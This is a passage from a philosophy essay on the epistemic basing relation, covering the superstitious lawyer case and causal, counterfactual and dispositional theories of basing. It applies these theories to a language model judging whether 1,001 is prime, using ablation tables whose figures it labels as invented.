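| A belief about support that explains the causing | Deviant | Deviant | Deviant |

McCain's account gives different results depending on how finely we divide the text into variables. If the whole equation is one variable, it can directly cause "No" through its signs or digits, and it then counts as a basis. If its meaning is a separate variable, we can change the meaning while keeping the signs, digits and length the same. If the answer doesn't change, the meaning isn't a cause, so there is no deviant causal chain to explain. Extra computation is simpler because the text affects the answer only through the hidden calculation, so it isn't a direct cause. McCain's account handles all three routes well if we choose the finer variables, but it doesn't require us to.

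Korcz's requirement is hard to apply because it is unclear where a model's cognitive structure ends. Each written token leaves the network and returns as input. If that counts as leaving the cognitive structure, all written reasoning is deviant, even when the network correctly uses a correct factorization. If the text counts as part of the structure, as a kind of working memory, all three bad routes are inside it too. In the human case, we can point to the teacup as the step outside the structure, but a network has no obvious counterpart, since it processes a divisor and a multiplication sign by the same kind of arithmetic on activations.

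"Cognitive trait" has the opposite problem, because it applies to too much. The tendency to answer "No" after multiplication signs is a stable disposition to give a certain answer in certain circumstances, and training produced it in the same way as any tendency to respond to divisors. Both tendencies seem to meet Turri's definition of a trait if the answer expresses a belief. It is less clear whether extra computation manifests a trait. A person who counts to ten before answering has a useful habit, but it would be odd to say that the counting manifests a disposition to believe that 1,001 is not prime. Turri could exclude the habit of following signs by counting only dispositions that respond to what supports a belief. That would improve the definition, but it would then rely mostly on the notion of responding to support.

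Ye's account gives the intended verdict in each case, since none of the routes depends on a belief that having such divisors shows that a number is not prime. But it may also exclude the good case. Suppose a network has learned to go from any proper divisor to "not prime" but has no further state that represents the divisor as supporting that answer. Its weights are a structuring cause, as in the computer mouse example, because they explain why the divisor has that effect. But they are not a belief, and Ye explicitly prefers a belief about support to a mere disposition.

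### Association and inference

The link between multiplication signs and "No" seems to be a simple association, like thinking of France when someone mentions Paris. If all of a model's transitions are like this, its answers have a basis only if association can establish one.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, deny that language models think. They argue that a model that thinks would have to be rational, because thinkers are by nature rational, but that it would not be, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain that "rational" here means making mostly correct inferences, and that an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. On Stoljar and Zhang's view, a model's premises would always be about statistical patterns of words, which do not support conclusions about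 the world.

That last step is doubtful. If most texts that mention 1,001 call it composite, this pattern of words is itself evidence that it is composite, since many of the people who wrote them could do the division.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise. A teacher who marks an inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the student made no inference, and making inferences is a way of thinking, so a model that reasoned badly would still be a thinker. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the student presumably gets other things right, whereas Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a supposed thinker whose premises never support its conclusions. But Gottlieb and colleagues also go through three theories of inference and find that each allows for bad inferences, or at least for failed attempts by a system capable of inference.

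Their own view is that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They take associations to be insensitive to reasons. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. Only two processes directly change an association: *extinction*, which weakens it by repeatedly presenting one item without the other, and *counterconditioning*, which attaches an opposite value to it, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard. If only these processes, and not reasons, can directly change a transition between two thoughts, the transition is probably associative.

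They classify further training on text as extinction. A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough training on text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, since low scores discourage an answer such as "that's a stupid question". Changing the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words counts as neither, because it doesn't act on any particular transition.

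The remaining case, conversation, is the hard one for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a user tells a model that 7 divides 1,001, the model may change its answer immediately, which the sick diner can't do. They reply that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, so the model can't acquire a belief from what the user says. They add that a consideration can be a thinker's reason for doing something only if the thinker believes it.

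This reply is the weakest part of their case. They count passing judgments as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. An activation state that represents 7 as a divisor of 1,001 could be such a judgment, and it needs no change in the weights. It would be strange to say that a person hadn't used a premise in an argument just because she forgot it a minute later. How a transition was learned doesn't settle the matter either, since students also learn to reason through practice and marks.

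Whether association can establish basing depends partly on what "association" means. If it means only that one representation activates another, the link from multiplication signs to "No" is clearly an association, but it doesn't make the factorization a basis for the answer. The same link would activate "No" after "1,021 = 1 × 1,021", although 1,021 is prime.

Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association, not as something sharply distinct from it. He describes lions in the Selous Game Reserve that rarely hunt giraffes but have learned to attack when one is stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness recognizes the situation as similar to earlier ones, so she doesn't need to apply a stated rule. She would see the same giraffe differently on firm ground.

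A network could treat factorizations in a similar way. If it has learned from many examples to answer "No" after "1,003 = 17 × 59" but not after "1,021 = 1 × 1,021", then, at least in these cases, its answers track what makes an equation a reason to answer "No". It may have learned one general rule, or it may judge each new equation by its similarity to earlier ones. Ye would still require a belief that the equation supports the answer. A causal theorist who requires only that the equation cause the answer because of what it represents can accept either process as basing the answer on the equation.

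## The superstitious lawyer and reasons that do not cause belief

Deviant causal chains show that a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In 1971, Keith Lehrer argued that a reason can also be the basis of a belief without causing it. He was arguing against a causal account that Gilbert Harman had published the year before. The title of Lehrer's paper refers to its main character as a "gypsy lawyer", but recent writers say "superstitious lawyer".

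In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, eight grisly murders have taken place. All the evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards, and when they indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes them. He then re-examines the evidence, finds a very complicated line of reasoning that proves his client's innocence, and recognizes that it is sound. But the case is so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the police have found the murderer of all eight victims. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome this desire, so without it he would believe that his client is guilty, despite the proof. He would still believe that his client is innocent if he had never found the proof.

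Lehrer holds that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. His argument against causal theories can be set out as follows:

1. The lawyer knows that his client is innocent.
2. He can know this only if he bases his belief on a good reason.
3. The proof is his only good reason.
4. The proof neither produces nor sustains his belief.
5. Therefore, a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

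The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Doxastic theorists can accept the argument, because the lawyer believes that the proof is a good reason. Marshall Swain agrees that the belief is based on the proof but keeps a causal theory by counting what the proof would have caused in other circumstances. The second premise is widely accepted, although Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* challenges the parallel claim about justified belief. Most of the dispute concerns the first and fourth premises.

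### Whether the lawyer knows

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) rejects the first premise in a footnote. The more clearly he imagines that the lawyer holds his belief "solely as a result of the cards", the more wrong it seems to him to say that the lawyer knows, or even justifiably believes, that his client is innocent.

Goldman gives a rationale for the footnote in the main text, where he goes through several principles that would make a belief justified regardless of what caused it and finds a counterexample to each. In one, Humperdink has been studying logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "or" statement with at least 40 different parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement whose seventh part is "I exist", so the statement must be true if he believes it. He doesn't notice this and believes the statement because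 of Fraud's rule. His belief isn't justified, even though it is guaranteed to be true.

Humperdink is very like a model that answers "No" about 1,001 because of a false rule about digits. He is less like the lawyer, who notices what proves his conclusion. Goldman considers requiring the thinker to recognize what guarantees the truth of the belief, but he rejects this because "recognize" is itself a term for a kind of knowledge, and he wants to explain justification without such terms. That reason concerns only the form of his theory. It leaves open whether recognizing a proof can justify a belief that the proof doesn't cause, so Goldman has only his intuition that the lawyer's belief is unjustified.

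Korcz reports that Robert Audi argued for the same verdict in 1983. If the cards had come out differently, the lawyer would have falsely believed that his client was guilty. He would have believed the client was innocent even if that had been false and nothing had supported it. He would also have believed other falsehoods, such as that the client's spouse was the murderer, if the cards had pointed to them. Audi concludes that the lawyer's belief isn't justified, because good evidence can't justify a belief if only luck kept the person from believing something false instead.

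Korcz replies that all three points depend on the cards being unreliable. We can suppose instead that they are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this. This change saves the first premise but undermines the third. If the lawyer knows that the cards are reliable, their verdict is an excellent reason for his belief, and his knowledge may rest on that alone. Korcz then has to argue that the belief is also based on the proof, on the ground that the lawyer sincerely recognizes that the proof supports it. A causal theorist will not accept that this recognition is enough, since that is the point in dispute.

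Audi also suspected the lawyer of rationalizing a belief he holds on other grounds. Korcz answers that he need not be, since he has no doubts about the proof and isn't dissatisfied with the cards and looking for something more respectable. This shows that the lawyer need not be insincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong about what her belief is based on, as the victims of Schaffer's debasing demon are.

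### Whether the lawyer draws an inference

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, allow that the lawyer may not know. On one common view, a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false given how she formed it, and the lawyer could easily have drawn different cards. Similarly, a driver who sees the only real barn in a district full of fake ones is justified in believing that it is a barn, though her belief could easily have been false. If the lawyer's belief is also justified, and a justified belief must be based on good reasons, the argument works without any claim about knowledge.

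Goldman also denies that the belief is justified, so Bondy and Carter need more than an opposing intuition. They argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises one believes is enough to base the conclusion on them. They define inference as a conscious act of considering premises and taking them to support a conclusion. To take premises to support a conclusion, a person must believe that her belief in the premises is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion.

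They insist on "her own" because of an example from Ram Neta. Roderick, on his deathbed, thinks his one worthwhile achievement is having solved a famous philosophical problem. Timothy then proves that the solution fails. Roderick now believes that it fails and that its failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He also comes to believe this conclusion, but out of despair rather than by inference. Bondy and Carter explain that Roderick sees a connection between the two propositions but not between his beliefs in them.

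The explanation is doubtful. Suppose Roderick, still in despair, then reflects that his belief about the failed solution is a good reason for his belief about his life. His despair still sustains the second belief, and the reflection has no effect on it. Bondy and Carter would have to say that he has now drawn the inference. It seems more accurate to say that he has found a defense for a belief caused by despair.

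Bondy and Carter also offer a simpler version of Lehrer's case. A lawyer works for a group of brain scientists who have made it impossible for evidence about her client's guilt or innocence to affect what she believes. She reasons carefully and recognizes that her evidence of his innocence is good, and she would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter find it intuitive that she infers that he is innocent and that her belief is justified. They challenge causal theorists to explain why a reason's lack of effect should matter when someone has made a normal inference.

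*Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause* (Schönherr 2022) gives one explanation. The reason for which someone holds a belief helps to explain why she holds it, and a reason can do this only if it is among the belief's causes. Another of Neta's examples illustrates this. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria. He believes the report, and believes that it justifies him in thinking that the bombing took place. But a few milliseconds earlier, subliminal messages from his television had caused him to believe that the bombing took place. The messages also caused a brief aphasia that prevents him from putting together what CNN said and his trust in CNN. The subliminal messages therefore explain why Toshiro believes that the bombing took place.

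Bondy and Carter could reply that Toshiro makes no inference, because the aphasia stops him from combining his beliefs, while their lawyer does combine hers. That is a real difference, but her evidence still doesn't explain why she believes in her client's innocence. Bondy and Carter say that a basis may explain a belief without causing it, and her evidence does explain why the belief is reasonable for her to have. But the basing relation was meant to capture the reasons for which people hold their beliefs.

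Bondy and Carter argue that Lehrer's lawyer can reason skillfully even though, without the cards, public feeling would have prevented him from following the proof. They compare him to a basketball player who makes a free throw in a gymnasium where the lights could have failed. She would have missed in the dark, but her shot was still skillful. They are right that the lawyer's reasoning can be skillful too. But the player's skill put the ball in the basket, whereas the lawyer's skill did nothing to produce his belief, so the comparison gives him credit only for recognizing the proof.

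### Belief and acceptance

Lehrer later distinguished belief from *acceptance*. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, explains that belief, for Lehrer, comes from a more or less automatic system of habit, instinct and need, while acceptance results from evaluating a claim with the aim of obtaining truth and avoiding error. The two usually agree, but they can differ.

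Lehrer's example is Mr. Raco, a racist who believes out of prejudice that members of a certain race are susceptible to a certain disease. He later becomes a doctor and finds evidence that this is true. The standard causal reply is that the evidence now sustains his belief, because he would keep it if he stopped being a racist. Lehrer answers by changing the story so that if Raco stopped being a racist, he would lose his whole view of the world, including this belief. Lehrer says that Raco's evidence justifies him in accepting the claim, even though prejudice explains his conviction.

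Mattey points out that a causal theorist can agree to all this and apply the causal requirement to acceptance instead of belief. Almost anything might explain why Raco believes the claim, but he accepts it because he has evaluated the evidence. Lehrer denies that the evaluation must causally influence the acceptance. Mattey finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how acceptance could then be the outcome of an evaluation. If Mattey is right, the proof is both a basis and a cause of the lawyer's acceptance of his client's innocence, while his belief is based on the cards, so every basis in the case would also be a cause.

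### Whether the proof really has no effect

Kevin Wallbridge attacks the fourth premise, and his preferred response is that the case is impossible. The premise requires that the lawyer, without the cards, could accept every step of the proof, see that it establishes his client's innocence, and still believe that his client is guilty. Wallbridge gives two reasons why nobody could do this. The first is that a belief, at least of the kind that can amount to knowledge, responds to conclusive evidence when the believer recognizes it as conclusive. An attitude that doesn't respond is something else, such as wishful thinking, or the sense of danger that people feel on a glass bridge they know to be safe. The second is that part of seeing that a conclusion follows is finding it compelling, so someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion hasn't seen that it follows. Wallbridge compares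 the lawyer's supposed state of mind to believing Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

The second reason relies on the plausible idea that a person must have some competence with a concept to use it. But competence is a general ability, and a person can have it and still fail on a particular occasion. A strong chess player who leaves her queen undefended in a panic still understands how a queen can be captured. Similarly, a lawyer who reliably draws conclusions from proofs in other cases may fail to do so in this one, where he is desperate for a different answer. The same reply works against the first reason if beliefs respond to evidence in general but not on every occasion. Bondy and Carter leave room for such a view, since they suggest that perhaps only someone whose beliefs normally respond causally to evidence can draw inferences at all.

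Wallbridge adds that even if the case is possible, it is so far from ordinary psychology that readers may replace it with something more familiar. They may imagine that the proof convinces the lawyer but he is in denial, with his emotions repressing the belief until the cards free him to admit it. Or they may imagine that emotion stops him from appreciating the proof until the cards calm him down. Wallbridge argues that in both versions the proof helps to sustain the belief, so a causal theory is compatible with the claim that the lawyer knows.

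Wallbridge says that in the version with blocked understanding, the lawyer believes his client is innocent when he appreciates the proof and believes the opposite when he doesn't. This correlation doesn't show that appreciating the proof causes the belief. Faith in the cards might separately sustain both, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. In Lehrer's order of events, the lawyer also held the belief before he had the proof.

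McCain's interventionist test does better. Suppose we keep the lawyer's appreciation of the proof fixed and remove his faith in the cards. If emotion works only by clouding his understanding, it can't affect him while that appreciation is fixed, so he still believes that his client is innocent. If we then remove the appreciation too, the belief disappears. The proof is therefore a cause of the belief alongside the cards, and Wallbridge's conclusion is correct. If emotion instead keeps him from believing the conclusion of a proof he fully appreciates, removing his faith in the cards is enough to end the belief, and the fourth premise is true.

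The published retellings differ on this point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the lawyer recognizes the proof, but emotion prevents it from causing belief. Jonathan Kvanvig's summary, which Bondy and Carter quote, says that without the cards, the lawyer would be "unable to see that the evidence establishes his client's innocence". Wallbridge is therefore right that the case is ambiguous. The ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Bondy and Carter still find the belief justified after stipulating that the brain scientists have removed every effect of the evidence.

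### A model that endorses a correct factorization

Suppose a user asks a language model whether 1,001 is prime and adds that she is sure it is. The model answers "No" because of the false rule about numbers that begin and end with 1. It then writes that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13 and that this conclusively proves 1,001 is not prime. When the user asks for a final answer, the model repeats "No".

The first "No" came before the equation, so the written equation can't have caused it. The second "No" came after the equation and could depend on it, but suppose it doesn't, and that replacing the equation with "1,001 = 1 × 1,001" would have left "No" just as likely. Suppose also that without the digit rule, the user's insistence would have led the model to answer "Yes". The digit rule then corresponds to the cards, the factorization to the proof, and the user's insistence to the lawyer's emotions.

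With the lawyer, each reader decides how to fill in the story. With a model, a researcher could find out by asking about 1,003, which is 17 × 59. The digit rule doesn't apply to this number, so the test removes the equivalent of the cards. If the user again insists that the number is prime, there are at least three possible results:

- The model gives the factorization and answers "No". Factorizations can then support its answers without help from the digit rule, even if the rule made the one for 1,001 unnecessary.
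- The model fails to find the factorization, or begins to doubt it. This resembles the lawyer whose emotions cloud his understanding.
- The model gives the factorization, calls it conclusive and answers "Yes". This is Lehrer's lawyer taken literally.

Goldman's intuition also applies to the model. If the digit rule alone fixes the "No", it seems wrong to call the answer justified merely because a good proof appears below it. Audi's points about luck apply too. Of the 100 four-digit numbers that begin and end with 1, 33 are prime, and the rule gives the wrong answer for all 33. Korcz's suggestion that we imagine reliable cards does not help here, because this rule is unreliable.

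The opposite intuition, that the lawyer deserves credit for taking the proof seriously, is much weaker for a model. We assume that a lawyer who finds a complicated proof and defends it in court has understood it. A model's statement that a proof is conclusive is weaker evidence of understanding, because the model may have learned to write such statements after equations whether or not it represents what the equations show. If it does represent this, the intuition regains some force. Even then, Bondy and Carter would require the model to represent its own belief about the divisors as a reason for its belief about 1,001, which is much more demanding than representing that numbers with such divisors aren't prime.

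Lehrer's distinction between belief and acceptance fits the model rather well. A habit produces the "No", while something like evaluation may produce the sentence endorsing the proof. If the factorization led the model to write that sentence because of what the factorization represents, a causal theorist can say that the endorsement is based on the factorization even though the "No" is not. The model could then correctly write that the factorization is a good reason for its answer, but not that it answered "No" because of the factorization.

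### True premises followed by the wrong conclusion

A language model can write "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so 1,001 is prime". Cox and colleagues found related failures in models' written reasoning, in which true premises are followed by conclusions they don't support. Wallbridge's claim that the lawyer is impossible concerns what a thinker can believe and understand, and a person can also say those words without believing them, so such texts are not direct counterexamples. Wallbridge could say that the model has no belief about whether 1,001 is prime, or that it hasn't grasped what a factorization shows.

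Whether this defense is reasonable depends on what the model does with other numbers. If it regularly gave correct factorizations and then called the numbers prime, there would be little reason to think that it understood the connection, and Wallbridge's description would fit. But suppose it draws the right conclusion from nearly every factorization and fails only when a user insists on the opposite. It then has the general competence that Wallbridge's second argument requires but doesn't use it in those cases. Anyone who attributes beliefs to models would have little reason to conclude from these exceptions that this one doesn't understand factorizations. A literal counterpart of Lehrer's lawyer would then be possible, and a causal theorist would have to argue, with Goldman, that its answer is unjustified.

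## Counterfactual and dispositional theories

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, Lehrer's lawyer would still have believed in his client's innocence if he had never found the proof. Wallbridge's *The peculiar case of Lehrer's lawyer* states the basic counterfactual account of basing, on which a belief is based on a reason if and only if the person would not hold the belief without that reason. This account gives the right result for the two jurors. Without the trial evidence, Miss Knowit would not believe that Mansour is guilty, but Miss Not would, because he would look just as suspicious.

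The basic counterfactual account fails when a belief is overdetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that has a leg at each corner and a fifth in the center. Either the four corner legs or the center leg alone would hold the table up. Suppose that Miss Knowit has only two reasons for her belief, the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses, and that either would convince her on its own. If we take away one reason, the other keeps her belief in place. The account then implies that her belief is based on neither, although she has more evidence than she needs.

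Wallbridge's statement of the account allows for a repair. A reason also counts as a basis if it belongs to a set and the person would not hold the belief if she had nothing in that set. If Miss Knowit had neither the fingerprints nor the eyewitnesses, she would not believe that Mansour is guilty, so both are bases. The repair needs a further restriction because a set that passes this test still passes when we add something irrelevant, such as her belief that the judge is left-handed. We can exclude such additions by requiring the set to be minimal, so that taking away only some of its members would leave the belief in place.

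With this restriction, the lawyer's proof is not a basis of his belief. Taking away the cards alone would end the belief, so the set containing both the cards and the proof isn't minimal, and the proof alone doesn't pass the test. Anyone who shares Lehrer's intuition about the lawyer has to use counterfactuals differently.

### Swain's pseudo-overdetermination

Marshall Swain did so in several works between 1979 and 1985. He accepts that the proof doesn't cause the lawyer's belief, but argues that it would have done so in the right circumstances, and he calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. In his definition, a reason *c* is a pseudo-overdeterminant of a belief *e* if and only if

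1. *c* is not a cause of *e*, not even as one of several sufficient causes, and
2. there is a set *D* of things that actually happened such that
   - everything in *D* helped to cause *e*, and
   - in a situation that lacked everything in *D* but still contained *c* and *e*, *c* would have caused *e* and would have been causally prior to it.

The imagined situation still contains *e*, the belief itself. Swain therefore asks what would have caused the lawyer's belief in his client's innocence if the lawyer had held it without the cards. He isn't asking what the lawyer would have believed without the cards, which is that his client was guilty. In Korcz's example, a person without the actual cause of her belief might have taken a different route, been run over by a bus and never formed the belief. Another of her reasons could still be a pseudo-overdeterminant, because Swain's test assumes that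 she still holds the belief.

To apply the test to the lawyer, we remove the cards and keep the proof and his belief. His desire to see his client as the murderer must also be absent, because it would have prevented the belief. Nothing else was stopping the proof from convincing him, so the proof would have caused the belief. The proof is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and Swain counts it as a basis.

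His full definition of basing covers ordinary causes as well. A belief is based on a set of reasons if the person has, or once had, each of them, and if having it either causes or pseudo-overdetermines the belief. A reason also qualifies if having it causes or pseudo-overdetermines having another reason in the set, and so on down the chain. Sally's forgotten newspaper article can therefore be a basis of her belief about broccoli. Perceptions and sensations such as hunger can also be bases.

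Jonathan Kvanvig objected in 1985 that one potential cause can keep another from taking effect even when the actual cause is removed. Suppose the lawyer also visited a fortune teller, who told him that his client is innocent, and he would have been convinced by this if he hadn't consulted the cards. Without the cards, the fortune teller's word would cause his belief, and the proof still wouldn't. Korcz answers with an extra clause that removes the other potential causes too. Kvanvig also imagined that, without the cards, the lawyer would have read and believed a story in the *National Enquirer*. Korcz replies that this is irrelevant because the lawyer never actually read the story, and Swain's test keeps his reasons as they are, apart from unavoidable changes.

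Even with these repairs, the theory is too permissive about which reasons a belief is based on. If Miss Not had believed Mansour guilty without finding him suspicious, the most likely cause would have been the trial evidence. The evidence is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant, and the theory implies that her belief is based on it. The theory then fails to distinguish her from Miss Knowit, which an account of basing was supposed to do. Swain could say that the evidence would not have convinced her, but nothing in the example suggests this. Many people who believe something for a bad reason would have been convinced by a good one if they had relied on it.

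Patrick Bondy has defended a condition like Swain's, and argues that a plausible account of basing must use counterfactual concepts. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, state the condition in terms of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. A reason that doesn't cause a belief can still be its basis if it does cause the belief in the close worlds where the person has both but the actual cause is absent. They admit that most philosophers reject this condition. They apply it to Schaffer's demon, which makes someone believe by a blind guess that he has hands. In the close worlds where he has the belief and the visual evidence but doesn't guess, the evidence causes the belief. On this account, his belief is based on good evidence as soon as he has that evidence, so the demon fails. I think the case shows instead that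 the account is mistaken, because the guess is still the only thing that explains why he believes he has hands.

Korcz has a counterexample in which the thinker rejects the reason. A lawyer has proof that her client could not have obtained the eighth murder weapon, but tarot cards lead her to believe that only his character explains his innocence, so she dismisses the proof and supposes that he did somehow get the weapon. Without the cards, she would not doubt the proof, and it would cause her to believe that he is innocent. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief is based on an argument she thinks is wrong. Swain could stipulate that her doubts would remain without the cards, but they would then need a new cause or none at all, and Korcz argues that this would change her situation more than letting them disappear. He suspects that any rule about what to hold fixed would face a modified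 version of the case.

### The pendulum case

In 1982, Joseph Tolliver raised a problem about the direction of basing. A pendulum's period, the time it takes to complete a swing, can be calculated from its length, and its length from its period. A physics student measures a pendulum, finds it is one meter long, and calculates that its period is about two seconds. Her belief about the period is clearly based on her belief about the length, not the other way round.

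Swain's test seems to reverse this. To apply it, we remove the measurement that caused her belief about the length and suppose that she holds both beliefs anyway. Tolliver claims that her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, since she knows how to calculate either from the other. If so, each belief is a basis of the other on this test.

*Asymmetry and Overdetermination* explains that counterfactual dependence, as Swain understands it, can run both ways between two events, and that he adds conditions to make causation run only one way. This is why his definition requires *c* to be causally prior to *e*. But the requirement applies to the imagined situation, in which the belief about the period would come first, so it doesn't exclude Tolliver's case.

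The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply. The student would have to make a new inference for the period to cause her belief about the length, and Swain could say that this changes her situation too much. The lawyer needs no new inference because he has already seen what the proof shows, so Swain can still explain the lawyer's case, as he wanted to.

The reply works for the student as Tolliver describes her. But suppose she has checked her arithmetic by calculating back from two seconds to one meter. She has then made the inference in both directions, so the test requires nothing new. Her belief about the length is still based on the measurement, and her check gives it no independent support, because she first got the two seconds from the one meter.

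### Dispositions to revise a belief

Evans (2012), in *The problem of the basing relation*, starts from the observation that "beliefs stand or fall with their bases". As Jewell (2015) describes it in *Believing for Reasons*, Evans's theory is that a belief is based on a mental state if and only if the person is disposed to revise the belief when she loses that state. Revising a belief means losing or weakening it through the proper functioning of the system that updates one's beliefs. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists the dispositional account as an alternative to both causal and doxastic accounts.

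Something can have a disposition even when the corresponding counterfactual is false. A glass packed in foam is disposed to break when dropped, even though it would not break if dropped now. A dispositional theorist can treat Miss Knowit's two reasons the same way. She is disposed to give up her belief if she loses the fingerprint evidence, but the eyewitnesses would keep her from doing so, as the foam would keep the glass from breaking.

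Evans refers to proper functioning to exclude strange connections between beliefs. He imagines that a brain tumor links his belief that he was born in Colorado to an unrelated belief about the rock climber Lynn Hill. If he lost the first belief, he would lose the second, but the second isn't based on the first. Evans says this change would not be an output of his revision system. Jewell points out that the tumor might have altered that system, so that it is now disposed to make the change. Evans can still answer that a change produced by a malfunction doesn't count as a revision, but his answer then depends on the difference between functioning and malfunctioning.

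Jewell's main objection, like Tolliver's, concerns the direction of basing. Wei believes that her brother is at home and that if he is at home, his lights are on, so she infers that his lights are on. A friend then tells her that the house is dark. Wei is still confident that her brother is at home, so she gives up the conditional belief. Jewell concludes that because Wei was disposed to do this, Evans must count her belief that the lights are on as a basis for the conditional belief, even though the conditional belief helped support her belief about the lights.

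I don't think the example shows this. Wei loses the belief that the lights are on, but she also learns that they are off, and it is this new information that conflicts with the conditional belief. If she had only forgotten her conclusion, she would have kept the conditional and could have drawn the conclusion again. Evans can therefore distinguish losing a reason from gaining evidence against it.

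His theory has more trouble with Jewell's other example, a system that revises beliefs according to what it would be useful to stop believing. Such a system may be working properly, but we can't learn anything about a person's reasons from its dispositions. Jewell proposes instead that to believe for a reason is to exercise a capacity to sustain one belief with another, a capacity whose function is to make beliefs sensitive to good reasons. This adds the causal requirement that the reason actually sustain the belief.

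*Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) offers a reason to leave causes out of the account, at least for background beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about. These beliefs may be contents of a single state that affects thought and behavior as a whole, rather than separate states that sustain one another. One content could still be based on another in virtue of how they depend on each other counterfactually. The dissertation keeps a causal theory for conscious thoughts. If this picture applies to language models, it fits the weights better than the activations that produce a particular answer, because the same weights help to store many facts.

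Other dispositional theories require more than having a disposition. According to *The Basing Relation* (2019), dispositionalists hold that a person bases a belief on a reason by *manifesting* a disposition to respond to that reason. A sugar cube is soluble while it sits in the bowl, but it manifests its solubility only when it dissolves. In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid criticizes earlier attempts to use dispositions to exclude deviant causal chains. He treats propositional justification as a disposition and doxastic justification as its manifestation, as Bondy and Carter explain in *Well-Founded Belief*. This fits Miss Not well, because her evidence disposes her to believe justifiably that Mansour is guilty, but her actual belief comes from suspicion and so doesn't manifest that disposition.

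### Two models that answer "No" about 1,001

To compare the theories, suppose that two language models answer "No" when asked whether 1,001 is prime. Each has two states in its activations that could lead to this answer. One is the *digit cue*, which represents the first and last digits and triggers the false digit rule. The other represents the factorization 7 × 11 × 13. A researcher removes one or both of these states and records the probability of "No". We treat a model as answering "No" when this probability is above one half. The probabilities are invented.

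| What the researcher removes | Probability of "No" in Model A (invented) | Probability of "No" in Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The factorization | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The digit cue | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The models differ only in the row where the researcher removes the digit cue and keeps the factorization. If she removes only the factorization, the probability of "No" falls by just 0.01 in both models, because the cue is enough to keep the answer at "No". She may then conclude that neither model uses the factorization. Removing both states doesn't distinguish the models either, since the probability is 0.10 in each. Once the cue is gone, removing the factorization lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10 in Model A, but only from 0.12 to 0.10 in Model B.

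The theories have these implications:

| Theory | Bases of Model A's "No" | Bases of Model B's "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic counterfactual account | None | The cue |
| Version with minimal sets | The cue and the factorization | The cue |
| Swain's theory | The cue and the factorization | The cue, and the factorization if something was blocking it |
| Evans's theory | The cue and the factorization, if each hides the effect of losing the other | The cue |
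| Causal theory | Depends on which states produced the answer | Probably the cue alone, but the numbers don't settle it |

The basic account fails for Model A because removing either state alone leaves the answer at "No". The version with minimal sets succeeds because removing both states changes the answer. In Model B, removing the cue alone changes the answer, so the factorization isn't part of a minimal set.

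On Swain's theory, both states are bases of Model A's answer even if one of them did nothing, because that one would have produced "No" without the other. Model B is harder, because two cases with the same four probabilities can give different results under Swain's test. In both, we have to suppose that the cue is gone and the model still answers "No", as it does with a probability of 0.12. If the factorization is simply too weak to affect the answer, something else would usually be responsible for the "No". But if the factorization has no effect because the user has insisted that 1,001 is prime, Model B is like Lehrer's lawyer. We would then suppose that this obstacle is gone too, and the factorization would count as a basis.

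Applying Evans's theory requires assuming that deleting a network's states gives evidence of its dispositions. A person normally loses a reason by forgetting it or learning that it is false, but the researcher deletes a state from outside, more as a tumor would. A network also has no obvious part whose function is to revise its answers. If we make this assumption anyway, Model A tends to give up "No" when it loses the factorization, but the cue keeps it from doing so. Model B has hardly any such tendency.

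A causal theorist needs to know what produced the answer when nothing was missing, and the numbers for Model A are compatible with at least three possibilities:

- Both states contributed to the "No", and either would have been enough.
- The cue produced the "No", and the factorization would have taken over if the cue had been absent.
- The factorization produced the "No", and the cue would have taken over.

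In the second case, for example, the network might contain a component that uses the factorization to produce an answer but stays inactive whenever an earlier layer has responded to the digits. Removing the cue would activate this component. The researcher would see "No" at 0.95 and might wrongly conclude that the network had also based its answer on the factorization before she removed the cue.

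Even Model B could have used the factorization. Perhaps the digits prompt the network to look for divisors, and it answers "No" because of the divisors it finds, or falls back on the digit rule if it finds none. Removing the factorization would then leave "No" in place because of the rule, and removing the cue would eliminate "No" because the network would never use the factorization. This explanation is probably less natural than that the cue alone produced the answer, but the deletions don't rule it out.

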